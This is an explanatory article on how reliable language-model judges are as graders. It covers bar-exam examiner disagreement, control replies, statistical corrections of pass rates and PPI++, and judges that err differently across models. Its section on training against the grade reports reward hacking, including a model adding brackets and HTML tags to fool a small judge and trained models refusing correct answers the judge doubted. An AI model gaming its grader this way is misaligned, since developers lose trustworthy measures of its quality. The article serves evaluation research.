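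People sometimes disagree because nobody has decided what the rule is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.75 on ten of the answers but −0.34 on the five answers to the remaining question.

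The official grading rules didn't cover a candidate who reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave the five answers of this kind 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the higher range, and none consistently graded like the strict examiner. Five answers are a very small sample, but they show how judges can agree with each other while experts disagree. The evaluator has to decide how such answers should be scored and write that rule into the prompt, because choosing the judge that best matches the majority of examiners would adopt the majority's rule without anyone having decided on it.

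### Control replies

A *control reply* is a reply whose correct grade the evaluator knows in advance. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) used three kinds of control reply to test the graders for a benchmark of German public law, which has 81 practice exam cases, each with a reference solution of about 7,000 words. Three judges compare a model's legal opinion with the reference, and the middle of the three scores counts.

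| Control reply | Score out of 100 | What a different score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 100.0 | The judge can't recognise a full match, or the prompt mixes up the texts |
| The reference for another case | 0.0 | The judge rewards length and legal style |
| The facts of the case, repeated | 0.0 | The judge rewards the wording of the question |

Some of the older judges tested by Thakur and colleagues failed even these simple tests. Several sometimes rejected an answer that was identical to a reference. Llama-2 70B accepted "Yes" and "Sure" as answers to many trivia questions, although its verdicts on real answers agreed fairly well with people's. The researchers suspect that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade the reference instead.

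Al Zubaer and colleagues call their controls the easy case, since a judge that has the reference needs no legal knowledge to spot an answer to the wrong question. The controls test only the two ends of the scale, so the researchers checked the middle by having a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the three judges did, with a correlation of 0.85. But for every 10-point rise in the judges' score, Claude's rose by only 5.6 on average. Claude was harsher on invented laws and reversed conclusions. No person has graded the essays, so the true scores are unknown.

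A reply can invent a law or reverse a conclusion and otherwise look much like the reference, so an evaluator also needs harder controls. Suppose a user asks, "A shirt costs £40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before, and how do you work that out?" The reference response is "It cost £50. A 20% discount leaves 80% of the price, so the price was 40 / 0.8 = 50."

| Control | Reply | Right verdict |
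|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase in another style | Happy to help! **£50.** You paid 80% of the full price, and 40 divided by 0.8 is 50. | accept |
| Correct reply by another route | Try £50. A fifth of that is £10, and 50 − 10 = 40, so £50 is right. | accept |
| Fluent wrong reply close to the reference | It cost £48. A 20% discount takes off 20% of the price, so the price was 40 × 1.2 = 48. | reject |

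A judge that rejects the first reply is reacting to style. One that accepts the first but rejects the second is treating the reference's method as the only correct one. A judge that accepts the third is grading by resemblance to the reference. For an open-ended prompt, the second reply can be one written by another expert.

The evaluator should write these controls for a few dozen prompts in each category, because one wrong verdict may be chance. A model can draft them if a person checks that each one is correct or wrong as intended. If the judge accepts 96% of the paraphrases, 60% of the correct replies that use another method and 5% of the wrong replies, the judge's prompt needs a sentence saying that other methods are allowed.

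Controls are good at finding faults in the judge, but they can't show how often it will be wrong in practice, because the tested models make a different mix of mistakes. Some of those mistakes are much easier to spot than the ones in the controls. So the error rates used to correct a score have to come from the real replies that people graded.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the sample shows that the judge accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 60% of bad ones. The pass rate would then be 40% if every reply were bad and 90% if every reply were good. An observed pass rate of 75% is 35 points above the bottom of that 50-point range, so the true share of good replies is 35/50, or 70%.

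In general, if p is the observed pass rate, a the share of good replies accepted and b the share of bad ones rejected, the corrected rate is

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1),

which here gives (0.75 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.70. Statisticians have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges.

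The raw rate can also be too low. This judge's raw rate is correct only when 80% of the replies are good. A model with 95% good replies would get a raw rate of 87.5%, because the judge wrongly rejects more of its replies than it wrongly accepts.

The formula still works when the human-graded sample and the test set have different shares of good replies, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. When bad replies are rare, the evaluator can therefore add more of them to the sample. A sample of 200 replies with only six bad ones would give a very imprecise estimate of how often the judge rejects bad replies.

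The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because a and b are estimates too. If people graded m₁ good and m₀ bad replies, and the judge then graded n others, the variance of θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)².

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this. The next table gives the margin for the same judge with n = 1,000 and 70% good replies in the sample. The last column gives the margin when we report only the share of the sample that people accepted.

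| Replies graded by people | Corrected pass rate | Human grades alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±33 points | ±20 points |
| 200 | ±12 points | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±8 points | ±4 points |

With 200 human grades, the corrected rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 58% to 82%. The raw rate would have a margin of under 3 points, but that margin would be centered on the wrong number. Having the judge grade more replies barely narrows the corrected rate's range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

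The last column shows that if the sample is a random selection of one model's replies, the evaluator would do better to report the human grades and ignore this judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the human grades alone. Even in the most favourable case, where half the replies are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval's data, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

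A weaker judge can still contribute if the evaluator starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them. A method called PPI++ computes

human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other replies − judge's pass rate in the sample).

Suppose people accept 70% of the sample, while the judge accepts 74% of it and 78% of the remaining replies. The remaining replies are probably a little better than the sample, and with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 72%. A worse judge gets a smaller λ, so a useless judge leaves the human figure almost unchanged. For the judge in the table, 200 human grades and the best λ would give a margin of about 5.6 points instead of 6.4.

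### When models err in different ways

The first formula could save the evaluator a lot of work, but only if the judge makes the same errors on every model. The evaluator could then measure the judge's error rates once and use them for all the models.

Suppose models A and B both give 70% good replies, and the judge accepts 90% of the good replies from each. But B's bad replies are more fluent, so the judge accepts 60% of them, compared with 40% of A's.

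| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good replies | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's raw pass rate | 75% | 81% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 70% | 82% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 70% |

The raw rates show a false gap of 6 points, and the shared correction doubles it to 12 because the formula divides by a + b − 1, which is 0.5 for model A. The worse the judge, the smaller this divisor, and the more the correction magnifies any difference between the models.

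*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true score was known to be 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
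| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two methods confidently picked the wrong model. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ picked the right model but overestimated its lead. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where a + b − 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

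The problem was harder to detect in mathematics, where the judge was more accurate and the difference between its error rates for the two models was within the margin of error. Gemma was 0.3 points ahead, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A difference in error rates that is too small for the check to detect can therefore still decide a close comparison.

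Fiedler recommends publishing a, b and a + b − 1 for each model, with their margins of error, and making a weaker claim when these numbers look bad. Calculating them requires human grades for every model, which uses up much of the expected saving.

A good reference reduces the judge's errors. In the experiment with questions about solar cells, Claude Opus 5.5 had an a + b − 1 of about 0.98 with the reference and 0.58 without it. At 0.98, the correction changes very little, and the judge has little room to treat models differently.

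### Training against the grade

Developers also use grades as rewards in training, which tests a grader much harder than grading a fixed set of replies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing either quality or bias. Exploiting a bias that shifts grades only slightly in ordinary use can become the easiest way for a model to earn a reward.

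*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an example in which a model was trained on school mathematics problems with a small Qwen model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test questions peaked early. The model had started adding many brackets and HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that those of these tricks that rely on the form of an answer carry over to new questions, unlike those that depend on one particular answer. The effects of a judge's doubts carry over too. Trained models refused to give correct answers they could produce if the judge had doubted that kind of answer, and using a panel of judges with the same doubt didn't prevent this.

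Shi and colleagues tested whether giving a judge references improves the model trained on its judgments. They had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 instructions, for about $40, and first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate them. The trained Llama model then wrote five replies to each instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, either with the reference (using RefEval) or without it. A second round of training made the best of the five replies more likely and the worst less likely. For comparison, they repeated this round with other graders choosing the best and worst replies.

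| Grader in the second round | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| The model itself, without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The model itself, with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

Judging with references raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.6 points over judging without them, and brought the model level with a specially trained reward model. Similarity scores were much less useful on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard they came within two points of the judge without references. RefEval also improved a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 4.9 and 2.3 points.

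All of these scores came from language models, a 2023 version of GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. A score of 73.1 on AlpacaEval would make an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 much better than GPT-4 Turbo, which is hard to believe. The model probably learned, in part, a style that the judges score highly. This doesn't account for all of RefEval's advantage, since the model trained without references had also imitated DeepSeek-V3, but the true advantage could be smaller or larger than 5.6 points.

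Results on the two benchmarks also differed when GPT-4o mini wrote the references instead, with RefEval's advantage over judging without references at 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), a different team from PEARL's, make a stronger claim for similarity scores. They argue that BLEU, an old translation metric, is an effective reward for instruction following. On about 900 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five references chose the reply people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply.

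They then trained three small models on 5,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, with either BLEU or that reward model as the grader. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, including MT-Bench and two versions of Arena-Hard.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 32.2 |
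| Reward model | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | – |

The random rewards are a good control because they show that Qwen's improvement didn't come from the training procedure alone. BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model with Qwen and slightly better with Llama, though Llama improved most by imitating the references.

BLEU's formula makes it difficult to inflate a score just by padding or shortening a reply. It measures what share of the reply's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference, so padding lowers the score. It also penalises replies shorter than the reference, multiplying the score of a reply half as long by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Good replies to the same writing prompt may also share facts and formatting, which BLEU can reward through word matches alone.

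The references have to be good, however. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with people more than 72% of the time. With one from a very small Qwen model, it agreed only 60.9% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the longer reply. BLEU also did poorly in mathematics, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

These results are consistent with those of Shi and colleagues, whose model also improved with ROUGE as the reward. Neither team compared BLEU directly with a judge that had the references. The benchmark scores in *BLEUBERI* again come from language-model judges, but people who compared the trained models' replies for the study rated the BLEU-trained models about as highly as those trained with the reward model. Their ratings make the claim more credible for the writing tasks that dominated the training, but they don't show that BLEU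 can safely grade a single reply.

An evaluator can put similar pressure on a grader without training anything. The tested model writes 16 replies to each of 50 prompts, and the grader scores them. For each prompt, people compare the highest-scoring reply with another chosen at random from the same 16, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the highest-scoring reply only about half the time, the grader is giving high scores for something people don't value, and the evaluator can read the highest-scoring replies to find out what it is.
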